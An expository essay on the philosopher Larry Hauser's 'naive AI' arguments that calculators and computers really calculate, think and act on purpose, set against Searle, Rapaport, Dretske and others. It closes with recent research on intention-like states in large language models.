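# Larry Hauser's case that computers really think, calculate and act

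## Hauser's position and the dispute it answers

The philosopher Larry Hauser argued, in a series of papers from 1993 to 1997, that computers already have some mental properties. When we say that a pocket calculator calculates that 7 plus 5 is 12, or that a desktop computer detects a keypress and tries to start up its printer, Hauser holds that the verbs are literally true of the machine and mean what they mean when we use them of people. He uses "think" to mean having mental properties, a usage he took from his chief opponent, and he counts one such property as enough. He does not claim that these machines are conscious or that they match human intelligence.

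That opponent was John Searle, whose Chinese room argument of 1980 is probably the best-known philosophical attack on the idea of a thinking machine. Hauser wrote his doctoral dissertation on Searle's argument at Michigan State University in 1993. He later wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Chinese Room Argument*, which lists him at Alma College.

The papers grew out of the dissertation. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993), Hauser used a calculator he calls Cal as his test case. He had read a version of the paper in Chicago in 1991, where William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, commented on it. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) collects the paper, the comments and Hauser's answer, "The Sense of 'Thinking'". Hauser's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993) is a reply to Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist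 who wanted a harder behavioral test for minds. *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence* (1994) extends the case to the actions of robots, and Hauser answered the philosopher Keith Gunderson's criticism of it the same year. The last of the series, *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), attacks Searle directly and has the clearest statement of Hauser's general position.

### The Chinese room

Searle asks us to imagine an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out when others come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle had a real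 program in mind, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's story-understanding program SAM. The man does everything the computer does and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing either, and that the same holds for a computer simulation of any mental phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the lesson as being that programmed computers may appear to converse but cannot understand language, even in principle.

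On Searle's account, the man lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. The symbols are about things only for the people outside. Computers likewise have only "as-if" intentionality, meaning that they behave as though they understood or wanted things but don't. Searle calls talk of their mental states "at best metaphorical". He also regards behavior as a mental notion, because saying that a man is walking to the store implies that he wants to get there. Hauser points out that Searle must therefore deny that SAM even processes stories, and that adding machines add.

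Searle accepts that a computer's symbols, like ink on paper, borrow meaning from the people who use them, but he considers this inferior to the intrinsic meaning of thoughts. Hauser replies that a fire lit from another fire is still a fire, just like one started by lightning. He also sees no practical difference in what the symbols are about. The word "cherry" refers to cherries in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet as surely as it does in the farmer's conversation, and philosophers who find reference puzzling in the spreadsheet should find it just as puzzling in the conversation.

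### Naive AI

Hauser calls his own view "naive AI". It is an inference from everyday evidence, and it runs in three steps:

1. Computers do intelligent-seeming things that move us to describe them as calculating, recognizing, detecting and so on.
2. This gives us prima facie warrant for taking the descriptions literally, that is, a justification that stands unless something defeats it.
3. The arguments on the other side are too weak to defeat it.

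We are therefore entitled to believe that some computers think. The evidence, Hauser writes, "is not bad and the arguments against are atrocious".

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. People who reject the sentence "machines think" still say that a computer is searching for a device, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that they would find it hard to talk otherwise. The second step needs a reason for trusting what we say, and Hauser takes one from an unlikely source, discussed below. The third step is a verdict on the arguments so far, so a good new objection could overturn the whole position even if the evidence stayed the same.

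The word "naive" distinguishes Hauser's view from those of other supporters of AI. Hauser observed that many cognitive scientists of the time believed in thinking machines only in principle. They reasoned that thinking is a kind of computation, that a universal Turing machine (Alan Turing's abstract model of a general-purpose computer) can compute anything computable, and that digital computers are such machines, within limits such as memory. They concluded that computers can think, even if none yet does. Hauser calls this the "high church" argument and rejects it. Turing's result holds only if we ignore speed, and Hauser thinks that timing matters to thought. He also thinks the argument has the order of support backwards, because the impressive performance of computers is what makes it plausible that thinking is computation.

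### Three claims under one name

Searle aims the Chinese room at what he calls "strong AI", a name that Hauser complains covers several claims that should be kept separate. Actual AI is the claim that some computers already think. Possible AI is the claim that computers can think or someday will. Essential AI, also known as computationalism, is the theory that anything that runs the right program thinks and anything that thinks is running one. Actual AI implies Possible AI, but neither implies Essential AI. A calculator might really calculate even though much of what goes on in a human mind is not computation. Naive AI is a case for Actual AI and does not depend on Essential AI.

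Searle's formal argument has three premises: programs are syntactic (a matter of symbols and rules), minds have semantics (meaning), and syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it. He concludes that programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them, which denies Essential AI. To reach a conclusion about the calculator on the desk, a reader needs a further argument, something like this: either strong AI is true or weak AI is (computers merely simulate thinking); the Chinese room refutes strong AI; so computers merely simulate thinking. This inference is invalid because in the first premise "strong AI" has to mean that computers think, while in the second it has to mean that thinking is computation. Hauser compares computing to beheading, which is enough to kill someone even though no truth of logic says that the beheaded die. Computing might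 likewise bring about thinking without being what thinking is.

A referee objected that this was unfair to Searle, who explicitly allows that machines might think, though not by means of formal programs. Hauser replied that Searle also says that a computer actually running SAM understands nothing, and added that he was not judging whether Searle himself makes the bad inference. The distinction is sound whether or not Searle misses it, but it does not refute the Chinese room argument. Searle also argues that the computer running SAM understands nothing because it has nothing the man in the room lacks, and this argument challenges Actual AI without relying on a theory of what thinking is.

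Hauser thinks the formal argument fails even against computationalism. Write P for being a program of the right kind, F for being formal, S for having semantics and M for being a mind. Read in the simplest way, the argument is:

- ∀x(Px → Fx)
- ∀x(Mx → Sx)
- ¬∀x(Fx → Sx)
- therefore ¬∀x(Px → Mx)

The third premise requires only that some formal things lack meaning. The uninterpreted symbol systems of a logic class make that true, but all the right programs could still have meaning and be minds, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Hauser then builds a stronger version, in which no purely formal property ever guarantees meaning. This version is valid, but it assumes that being a program is a purely formal property, which Hauser denies. He argues that a stored program has the same syntax as a running one, yet nobody supposes that a program sitting on a diskette thinks, so running must involve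 something besides syntax.

I find the first of these points better than the second would suggest of the pair.

The simple version of Searle's argument does have a gap. The point about running programs is weaker, because Searle can grant that running a program adds time and causation but still deny that it adds meaning, since the man in the room is running the program. Hauser anticipates this reply. If we take the result of the thought experiment, that programs don't suffice for semantics, as a premise, Searle's conclusion follows at once. The argument then depends on whether the man really fails to understand, and Hauser objects that Searle relies on the man's own sense of not understanding.

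### Behavior as evidence

Hauser treats intelligent behavior as evidence of mind, which distinguishes his position from behaviorism, the doctrine that acting intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. Behaviorism defines mind, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. If someone could conceivably answer like a Chinese speaker and understand nothing, then understanding Chinese is not the same thing as answering like a Chinese speaker. Hauser can accept this because evidence can be good despite conceivable exceptions, just as a blood test is useful even though a healthy person might test positive. To discredit the evidence, Hauser argues, Searle would have to show that fluent conversation actually occurs without understanding. The Chinese room doesn't show this, since no human being could work through such a program by hand at anything like the speed of conversation,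 or even of correspondence.

Better evidence can also overturn a conclusion, and on this Searle is closer to Hauser than their rhetoric suggests. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Searle concedes that if a robot looked and behaved much as we do, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that a formal program produced the behavior. So both men give behavior some weight, but they disagree about whether knowing how a machine does something cancels our reason for saying that it does it. Searle's concession covers only a humanlike robot, though, and the machines Hauser cared about were not humanlike.

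### Partial Turing tests

Turing proposed the best-known behavioral test in 1950. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought we should grant that the computer thinks if it escapes detection often enough. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of guessing right after five minutes. The computers Hauser discusses in his papers were nowhere near passing, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questioners at the 2000 Loebner Prize contest still had a 100 percent chance of guessing right.

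Hauser thinks that failing the Turing test is very weak evidence that a computer can't think. Turing offered his test as a way for a machine to qualify as a thinker. Three centuries earlier, René Descartes had proposed two similar tests to rule out candidates, one of conversation and one of sensible action in all the contingencies of life, and he concluded that animals have no minds. Anyone who says that a computer can't think because it fails the Turing test must say the same of cats, which also fail it. Turing remarked that the odds might be weighted too heavily against the machine, because a man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

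Harnad proposed a stricter test than Turing's, the Total Turing Test, which requires a candidate to do everything a person can do in the world of objects and people, indistinguishably from a person. He presented it as a stricter version of what we already do when we judge that other people have minds. Hauser replies that we ordinarily ask for much less. We say "DOS detects keypresses" (DOS was the operating system of most personal computers of the period) and "Fido wants to go out", though neither DOS nor Fido could pass Turing's test, let alone Harnad's. We rely instead on partial Turing tests, limited behavioral tests for one mental ability at a time. We say DOS detects keypresses because a letter appears when we press a key, and that Fido wants to go out because he scratches at the door. Hauser cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that we don't deny someone the capacity to love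 because they can't do differential calculus.

Harnad also conjectured that linguistic ability depends on bodily ability. Hauser replies that if this is true, passing the conversational test is already evidence of the bodily abilities, so the bigger test is unnecessary. If it is false, a machine might understand language but handle objects badly, and the bigger test would wrongly fail it. Another referee suggested that the full tests are only meant to detect a human type of mind. Hauser answers that the dispute is over whether computers have any sort of mind at all, and he doubts that Harnad would accept that they have real minds of a nonhuman type, as cats do. He argues that cats fail the tests too, and if their failure doesn't show that their apparent mental abilities are unreal, a computer's failure doesn't show that about its abilities either.

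One obvious objection to partial tests is that they are too easy to pass. Searle warns that water running downhill behaves as if it were "ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance", and that if such behavior counts, then everything is mental. Hauser replies that likeness in behavior comes in degrees and that we already use those degrees. For example, DOS acts very much as if it recognizes certain commands and only a little as if it hates its user. This is enough to show that attributing mental properties to computers doesn't commit us to attributing them to rivers. But it leaves open how much likeness is enough, and a thermostat that "tries" to keep a room warm is a harder case than a river.

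### Who has to show that a word has two senses

The second step of naive AI goes from how we talk to how things are. Searle can agree that we say calculators calculate but deny that we mean it literally. Hauser answers with a rule from Searle's own 1975 essay on indirect speech acts, such as requests phrased as questions. Searle says there that Occam's razor puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a sentence is ambiguous: "One does not multiply meanings beyond necessity." Hauser argues that, by this rule, anyone who says "calculates" means one thing of an accountant and another of a machine has to show it. He makes the same demand of Rapaport, who distinguishes a minimal from a maximal sense of "thinking", in the exchange that the two collected.

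The rule applies better to Rapaport's proposal than to Searle's. Rapaport posits two senses of a word, whereas Searle says that our talk about computers is metaphor, which needs no second sense. "The water is trying to reach the sea," for example, uses "trying" in its ordinary meaning and is false if taken literally. Hauser therefore needs a further reason to think that we are speaking literally. He says that we can usually tell when we are speaking figuratively, and that only some of our talk about computers seems figurative to us. We notice that "DOS erased my files because it hates me" is a figure of speech, but "DOS recognizes the dir command" (the instruction to list files) doesn't strike us as one.

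This is decent evidence about what speakers mean, but weaker evidence that what they mean is true. People say that the sun goes down without hearing any metaphor in it, though the sun does not move around the earth. But we stopped taking sunsets literally because astronomers had excellent arguments against doing so, and Hauser challenges Searle to produce equally good arguments about computers.

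## The argument that a pocket calculator thinks

Hauser tested his position on a pocket calculator. If a machine that does so little has even one mental property, it is hard to deny mental properties to computers that do far more. Opponents of AI saw this danger too, and Hauser cites Dretske's remark that once we credit any computing device with a mental ability, even adding, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". Descartes reasoned similarly about animals. He saw no reason to grant thought to some of them without granting it to all, and he found oysters and sponges too imperfect to have it. Hauser finds it ironic that philosophers once denied minds to animals because animals can't do mathematics, and now deny minds to machines that can, because the machines lack the emotions and senses that animals have.

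### The syllogism

The argument is short:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Hauser uses "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic, including percentages and square roots. He claims that whatever calculates thinks, but he allows that something can think without calculating. His cat, Mary Jane, knows where her food bowl is but can't add. His two premises, that calculating is thinking and that a pocket calculator calculates, both look obvious, and it follows that the calculator thinks. Most people would deny that conclusion, but Hauser thinks they should give up the intuition that calculators don't think.

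Critics who accept both sentences as ordinary speech must show that the argument commits the fallacy of four terms. A syllogism like this one has three terms, and "calculates" connects the other two. If the connecting word changes its meaning between the premises, there are four terms and the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, every bank lends money and the edge of a river is a bank, but it doesn't follow that river edges lend money. A critic therefore has to find something that real calculating requires and Cal lacks.

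Hauser considers four possible requirements for calculating: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. He rejects any requirement that would imply that people don't calculate, or that we can't tell whether they do. He thinks consciousness fails this test, since each of us can observe only our own.

A critic can also reject the argument without claiming an ambiguity, by granting that Cal calculates in the ordinary sense but denying that calculating is always thinking. Before anyone built a walking robot, "whatever walks is alive" might have seemed obvious too. Hauser supports the premise that calculating is thinking by saying that "think" is a general term for many mental activities, and he cites two lists of them, one from Descartes and one from a dictionary. Neither list includes calculating, though the dictionary's has "reason" and "infer", which come close.

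### Autonomy

People often object that computers "can only do what we tell them". Hauser asks how we know that human beings are any different. If we know it from an introspective feeling of freedom, each person knows it only about themselves and can't tell whether anyone else really calculates. If the feeling is not good evidence, we don't even know that we are free, yet we are quite sure that we have beliefs and desires. A critic would have to show that some human acts are free in a strong metaphysical sense and that no computer's acts are or ever could be. Hauser has no idea how anyone could show this without relying on introspection.

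In the exchange that Hauser and Rapaport collected, Rapaport agrees with this and answers two objections. One is that a calculator's wiring and programming limit what it can do, and he replies that our physical makeup limits us too. The other is that a calculator is predictable, and he replies that calculators can surprise their users. On many of them, entering a number, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing the equals key repeatedly raises the number to successively higher powers, a feature the manual often leaves out.

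Hauser's dilemma leaves out a modest kind of autonomy that we can observe from outside. An accountant can choose which sums to do, or refuse to do them, and Cal can't. But it is hard to see why adding should require this, since a schoolchild who does only the sums the teacher sets is still adding.

### Intentionality

Searle objects that a computer's symbols are about things only for us. Hauser suspects that this is the objection from consciousness again, because Searle offers no outward sign of whether symbols mean something to their user. He prefers Dretske's version, which does offer one. According to Dretske, signs mean something to their user because of causal connections with the things they stand for. The sight or sound of a dog can prompt me to think "dog". A computer programmed in Prolog can store the rule that dogs are animals, but it has no such contact with dogs, so the symbol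 doesn't signify dogs to the computer.

Hauser answers that this would deprive some people's words of meaning too. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a color, and that color is related to sight roughly as pitch is to hearing. Helen Keller was deaf and blind, and Dretske's account seems to imply that most of the words in her books meant nothing to her, or much less than they mean to us. Hauser finds this absurd. Rapaport points out that Keller did have causal connections with things, through touch, so her case shows that the connections can be indirect, but not that a thinker can do without them. Hauser allows that some may be necessary.

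Numerals are an easier case for Hauser, because nobody can see or hear the number two. A causal account can reasonably demand at most that a user of numerals be able to count things with them, and these things needn't be in the outside world. A person deprived of all outside sensation could still count their breaths, or the times they carried a digit in a mental sum. Hauser concludes that Cal can mean two by the binary numeral "10" if it can count key presses and the repetitions of a step in its program.

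Rapaport objects that Cal can't count key presses because it is only a pocket calculator. He suggests instead, crediting Stuart Shapiro, that Cal connects the numerals on its buttons and display with numbers, which are data structures in its wiring, and the operation signs with operations it carries out. Rapaport admits that the data structures are arguably numerals too. If they are, Cal only connects symbols with other symbols, whereas Dretske asked for a connection with the world.

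Hauser would do better to use a desktop computer as his example, since it is doubtful whether Cal's symbols meet Dretske's causal requirement. A desktop computer can count keystrokes, and one such case is enough to refute the general claim that no computer's symbols meet the requirement.

Counting doesn't fully answer Dretske (1986), who argues in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* that computers don't even do arithmetic. On his view, they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, and symbols carry information for a machine only if they have some relevance for it. A keystroke counter may keep an accurate total that doesn't matter to it. But many of the sums a clerk does don't matter to him either, only to his employer. Dretske could reply that the clerk uses the same numerals to count his wages, but then the rest of the clerk's life makes his sums real calculation,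 which is the objection from unity.

### Unity

Philosophers since Plato have held that a mind, unlike a body, has no parts, and some have used this to argue that the soul is immortal. Rapaport finds this idea vague and outdated. In the version relevant here, nothing has any mental ability unless it has enough connected abilities of various sorts. Hauser thinks that all the other objections depend on something like this, because each amounts to the claim that arithmetic without some further ability isn't really calculation.

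Hauser replies with a second machine, a laptop he calls Sparky, which could run a program that does the same sums as Cal by the same steps. Sparky can also do other things, or could with other programs. Hauser thinks it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't when both follow the same procedure. A person who worked through Cal's procedure by hand would also be calculating. Anyone who still wants to exclude Cal has to explain how many other abilities a calculating thing needs, which ones, and why.

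The Sparky example works only if following the same procedure is enough to do the same thing, and a defender of unity would deny that it is. Pushing a piece of wood two squares forward is a chess move only if a game is going on. Calculating might depend on its surroundings in the same way, so Hauser's demand for a reason is the stronger part of his reply.

The philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that beliefs and desires come only in large, coherent sets, so that there is a "dramatic" difference between having some and having none. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), explain his reasoning with the intention to pour a cup of coffee, which would have no content if the person had no idea what pouring was or didn't believe that coffee was a liquid. A similar argument about Cal would be that nothing can work out that 7 plus 5 is 12 unless it knows a good deal about numbers and what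 they are for.

Strasser and Wilby reject Davidson's view as a general account of who can act together with others. They cite evidence that infants and animals can do so without an adult's network of beliefs. They also object that if the divide were all-or-nothing, minds would have to appear in one jump, both in evolution and in each child's development, whereas the change seems gradual. This is a good reason not to require Cal to have a complete human mind. But infants and animals have many connected abilities, so the evidence about them doesn't show that one ability can exist alone.

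*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a more recent defense of machine minds, raises a different problem for Cal. Cappelen and Dever start much as Hauser does, from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then argue that mental features come in networks: anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, anything that knows things has beliefs, and anything that acts has intentions. They treat these connections as strong evidence and take no position on whether the connections are necessary. Someone could accept their argument and still think that a creature could have a single mental state and no others, as long as they regarded such creatures as anomalies that we are unlikely to meet.

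Cal, as Hauser describes it, might be such an anomaly. If things that calculate usually have beliefs and goals too, and Cal shows little sign of either, that is some evidence that Cal doesn't calculate. Hauser can't dismiss this evidence by saying that something could calculate without beliefs or goals, because his own case also rests on evidence. His best answer is probably that these traits go together in living creatures, which need many abilities to survive, whereas engineers routinely build machines for one job.

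*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows that even thermostats have goals and representations in "some sense", though they may lack beliefs, desires and consciousness. Hauser and Rapaport disagree over questions like whether this is the same sense in which people have goals and representations.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

Rapaport reports that he first thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but that his colleagues then convinced him Hauser was right. His comments try to explain both reactions. He takes "thinking" to mean exhibiting mental abilities, ranging from minimal thinking (at least one ability) to maximal thinking (all or most of them). He roughly equates maximal thinking with passing the Turing test.

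If "thinking" means minimal thinking, Rapaport accepts the syllogism but calls it "unastounding". It resembles the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts in a very weak sense of "belief". If "thinking" means maximal thinking, he holds that calculating isn't thinking and that Cal doesn't think. A machine could do arithmetic and fail the Turing test, or pass it without being able to do arithmetic. Reading "calculating" more broadly as computing doesn't help, since cognitive scientists who connect thinking with computing suppose that all thinking is computing, not that all computing is thinking.

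Unlike Searle, Rapaport has no doubt that Cal calculates, because he believes that anything that executes an algorithm for calculating is calculating. He uses the objections from intentionality and unity only to show that Cal isn't a maximal thinker. Cal doesn't know what adding is or what the number 1 is, and it can't set its own problems or interpret its answers.

Sparky does no better by this standard. Rapaport doubts that word processing is a mental ability, and Sparky's programs are unconnected. He imagines an endless version of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, in which every kind of program shares all its data, and says that a computer running it might count as thinking.

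Rapaport also accuses Hauser of defending a weaker claim than the one he announced. Hauser introduced "Cal thinks" as a claim most people would deny. Rapaport thinks they would be denying that Cal thinks as we do, and that Hauser has shown only that Cal does one of the things that count as thinking.

Rapaport then asks how simple a calculator can become before it stops thinking:

- Cal Jr. can only add.
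- MiniCal can add only 2 and 3.
- MicroCal, which Rapaport credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a card with the sum "2 + 3 =" on its front and the answer, "5", on its back.
- NanoCal is a piece of paper with the whole equation written on it.

The next examples are a book of mathematical tables, the text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia. Rapaport thinks that Hauser has to accept Cal Jr. and MiniCal, but he is tempted to say that we cross a boundary somewhere after them. He suggests that it lies between dynamic systems, meaning physical devices that execute programs, and static ones such as texts.

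This boundary would suit Hauser, because it excludes the card without requiring a calculator to have a rich mental life. But it still counts MiniCal as a thinker, though MiniCal does little more than a doorbell when someone presses the right buttons and a "5" appears. Hauser could say that MiniCal behaves very little like a person who can add, so the evidence that it calculates is weak, but he would then have to say how much arithmetic is enough.

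### Degree and sense

In "The Sense of 'Thinking'", Hauser answers that even the minimal conclusion is controversial, and so not trivial, because Searle and Dretske both deny it. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle (1980) groups adding machines with cars as things that "understand nothing". Searle regards "the adding machine knows how to add" as a metaphor, natural to us because our tools are extensions of our purposes. Hauser finds this view as amazing as Descartes's denial that cats see and hear. He suspects that opponents of AI say such things because they can't identify a separate sense of "thinking" that would let them admit that calculators calculate.

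Maximal thinking roughly amounts to passing the Turing test, so Hauser objects again that cats would fail. Even Searle thinks cats and frogs have minds, though he is unsure about grasshoppers.

Hauser's main reply is that a word can keep the same sense when it applies to different amounts. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Hauser likewise supposes that he has more mental properties than Mary Jane, and that they both have them in the same sense. He adds that Rapaport's picture, a range with people at one end and calculators near the other, suits a single sense of "thinks" better than two. Since the burden of proof is on whoever claims a word is ambiguous, he concludes that Rapaport hasn't shown that the syllogism equivocates on "thinks".

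This shows that a difference of degree doesn't by itself create a difference of sense, but it doesn't rule one out. Everything has a temperature, yet a parent who says that a child "has a temperature" means a high one. The broad and narrow senses of the word differ in degree, and "thinks" could work the same way. People can say "my calculator adds, but it doesn't think" without feeling that they have contradicted themselves, which is some evidence that it does. Hauser would say that they are mistaken. He doesn't need to deny that a narrower sense exists, however, because he claims only that Cal thinks in the general sense and leaves it to his opponents to define another.

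Hauser and Rapaport therefore disagree mostly about a word. Both believe that Cal calculates, and neither believes that it has anything like a human mind. Hauser's disagreement with Searle is more substantial. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English stories well, French ones less well, German ones even less well, and Chinese ones not at all. But he puts the machine's understanding at zero, so the comparison with the lake and the glass has no force against him unless Hauser first shows that the machine understands at least a little.

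## The argument that robots and computers act on purpose

In "Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence," Hauser uses Searle's own theory of action to argue that robots and computers sometimes act on purpose. Searle holds that behavior is a mental notion. If he is right, a machine that really does something on purpose has at least one mental property.

### Subtracting the movement

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that my arm went up from the fact that I raised it. Searle's answer is my intention to raise it, which causes the movement when I raise my arm but not when someone else lifts it.

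Hauser points out that we distinguish actions from mere movements in robots much as we do in people. A technician might lift a robot's arm to check its alignment, as a doctor might lift a patient's. A robot's arm can also jerk upward because of a short circuit, much as a person's can during an epileptic seizure. In neither case does the robot raise its arm, so something must be different when it does. Searle can't say that the difference is an intention, because he thinks computers have none, and his analysis offers no other explanation. Hauser concludes that robots do act, and that either they have intentions or intention isn't what separates actions from movements.

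As Hauser himself points out, this dilemma proves less than it seems to. When the wind uproots a tree, something also remains after we subtract the tree's coming up, namely the wind's bringing it about, yet nobody thinks the wind intended it. Searle could accept that robots act only as the wind does. Hauser still concludes from the dilemma that the difference between a robot's acting and its merely moving depends on what goes on inside the robot. Searle calls a state "intrinsic" if it really exists in the agent and observers don't just read it in, and Hauser thinks this difference qualifies. He needs a further argument to show that robots act on purpose.

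### Three grades of action

Hauser distinguishes three grades of action, each a special case of the one before:

- **Causal action** requires only that the right sort of causal chain runs through a thing, as when the wind uproots a tree.
- **Purposeful action**, which he also calls voluntary or full-blooded, is something done on purpose, as when a dog fetches a ball.
- **Deliberate action** is what a mentally competent adult plans beforehand, and it carries full legal and moral responsibility.

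Hauser claims that computers act purposefully, but supposes that they never act deliberately. This supposition does little to weaken his case, because small children and animals don't act deliberately either, nor do adults in the heat of passion, and we don't conclude that they have no minds.

Twitches, movements that someone else forces on us, and side effects are not purposeful. Hauser explains side effects with an example from Davidson. I raise my arm to flip a switch, and I flip the switch to turn on the light, which happens to alert a prowler. Turning on the light (e) and alerting the prowler (f) are one event, but I do only the first on purpose. So "I do e on purpose" and "e = f" can both be true while "I do f on purpose" is false.

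Davidson says that we act "under descriptions". Searle prefers "under aspects", because animals without language do it too. If a dog called Rover tears up the flower bed while fetching the ball, he acts under the aspect of fetching the ball and not of tearing up the flower bed. Hauser thinks that a robot that turns on the light likewise aims to turn on the light and not to alert anybody.

### The printer

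Hauser's main example is his own MS-DOS computer. When he enters the print command, the computer initializes the printer (gets it ready to print), or tries to, since he often forgets to switch the printer on. The printer stands to the east, so initializing it is the same event as sending electric signals east. Hauser claims that the computer initializes the printer on purpose but doesn't send signals east on purpose. His reason is that if he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still initialize it.

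Searle argued that intentions cause actions because they support counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, someone who wants the light on would have flipped a different switch if that switch had controlled the light. Hauser replies that programs support counterfactuals too. Which program is running depends on whether the computer is on and which diskette is in it, and these are facts about the computer that don't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

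The counterfactual is too weak to establish a purpose by itself. A river that flows east because the land slopes east would have flowed west if the land had sloped west. Its course depends on the slope rather than the compass direction, but the river isn't trying to get downhill. Hauser therefore needs the program as well as the counterfactual. A program, unlike anything in a river, is an inner state that explains the pattern and that we can replace while leaving the rest of the machine alone.

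Moving the printer also rules out only one rival description. If Hauser had plugged some other device into the printer's socket, the computer would presumably have sent it the same signals. This suggests the computer was only sending certain signals to a certain socket. Hauser could say that the computer would be making a mistake, like a person who flips the wrong switch, but such a person usually notices and tries another. A computer that checked for a response from the printer, and looked for the printer elsewhere if none came, would be a much better example of acting on purpose.

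### Whose aim it is

Hauser says that alerting the prowler is not the robot's aim because nobody designed and programmed it to do that. A critic can answer that the robot's aims therefore belong to the programmer. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes this as the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when the machine surprises the designer.

An aim can come from someone else and still be a person's own. For example, an employee who sets up a printer because her manager told her to does it on purpose. But she has her own reasons for doing what the manager says, and Hauser's computer doesn't.

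Programming mistakes are a harder test. Suppose a programmer wants the print command to initialize the printer, but a coding error makes it blank the screen. If the computer's aim is whatever its program does, it blanks the screen on purpose, though everyone would call this a fault. If its aim is what the programmer had in mind, the aim isn't intrinsic to the computer. Hauser should probably say that the program determines the aim and that we call the result a fault because of our own purposes, just as a badly trained guard dog that bites the mail carrier still bites on purpose.

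The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised a more radical objection in 1981. She argued that computers can't act at all, because acting requires intentions and intentions require a first-person perspective. On the account of intention she adopted, to intend something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. A description can't replace the "I", because people can fail to realize that a description applies to them. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realizing that he was the killer. Baker held that computers can only process information about themselves from the outside, and that no amount of such information gives them this kind of self-knowledge.

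Berkich replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before running from a saber-toothed tiger would lose time and probably die. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, on which I do one thing with the intention of doing another if I favor the second, believe that the first will accomplish it, and act because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the act in the right way. Suppose Smith wants to fly to England and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. If a hijacker then diverts the plane to England, Smith gets what he intended only by luck.

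Davidson's account doesn't mention a first-person perspective. A critic might say the belief has to be about oneself, but Berkich thinks it is enough for a machine to represent itself, without being conscious of itself. Baker herself later allowed that a dog can reason about where to dig for its bone without a concept of itself.

This would remove the obstacle Baker raises for Hauser. But Davidson requires a belief as well as an aim, and it is hard to see what in DOS would count as believing that these signals will initialize the printer.

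Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car with notched disks, each of which sends the car along a fixed route chosen by whoever cut the notches. Many machines instead gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or run programs that evolved through mutation and selection and that, strictly speaking, nobody wrote. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their destinations from mission control, but they built their own maps and compared possible routes before setting off. Berkich calls this forming intentions "of the crudest sort", and he adds that showing that a computer can have beliefs and desires takes further argument.

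The rovers are therefore a better case for Hauser than his printer. No engineer aimed to go around a particular rock, because none had seen it. DOS is much closer to the toy car.

### Intentions in language models

The programmer has even less to do with the details in a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers don't write its inner workings by hand. The model acquires them in training, largely by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for states in these models that resemble intentions. He explains his method in *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. He starts from five features that philosophers associate with human intentions:

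- They direct action, whereas beliefs describe the world.
- They can concern the distant future.
- They can leave details open.
- They commit us to one option among several.
- They shape our further plans.

One of his two candidates is the "function vector", a pattern of internal activity that researchers found when they gave models examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. When they inserted the pattern for opposites while a model processed only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

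The other candidate comes from research published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers gave Claude a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude added a line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. It made "rabbit" more likely at the end and influenced the words leading up to it. *What's the Plan?* reports similar results across many models, in question answering as well as rhyme. In that study, researchers could change a model's rhyme or answer by altering its internal activity.

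This is better evidence of an aim than Hauser's printer example, for two reasons. The researchers changed the inner state itself, whereas Hauser imagined moving something outside the computer, and no programmer had the word "rabbit" in mind.

Williams still considers the result mixed. Both candidates seem to direct what the model does, and the rhyming case looks like planning, but it is less clear that the model commits to an ending. Representations of other possible endings, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. The model then picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so another run might end differently. Someone who intends to spend a vacation in Denmark has ruled out spending it in Thailand, whereas the model seems only to lean toward one ending.

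Williams and several colleagues are more positive in a paper on AI and art (abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page). They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs, and argue that at least some generative models may have all three.

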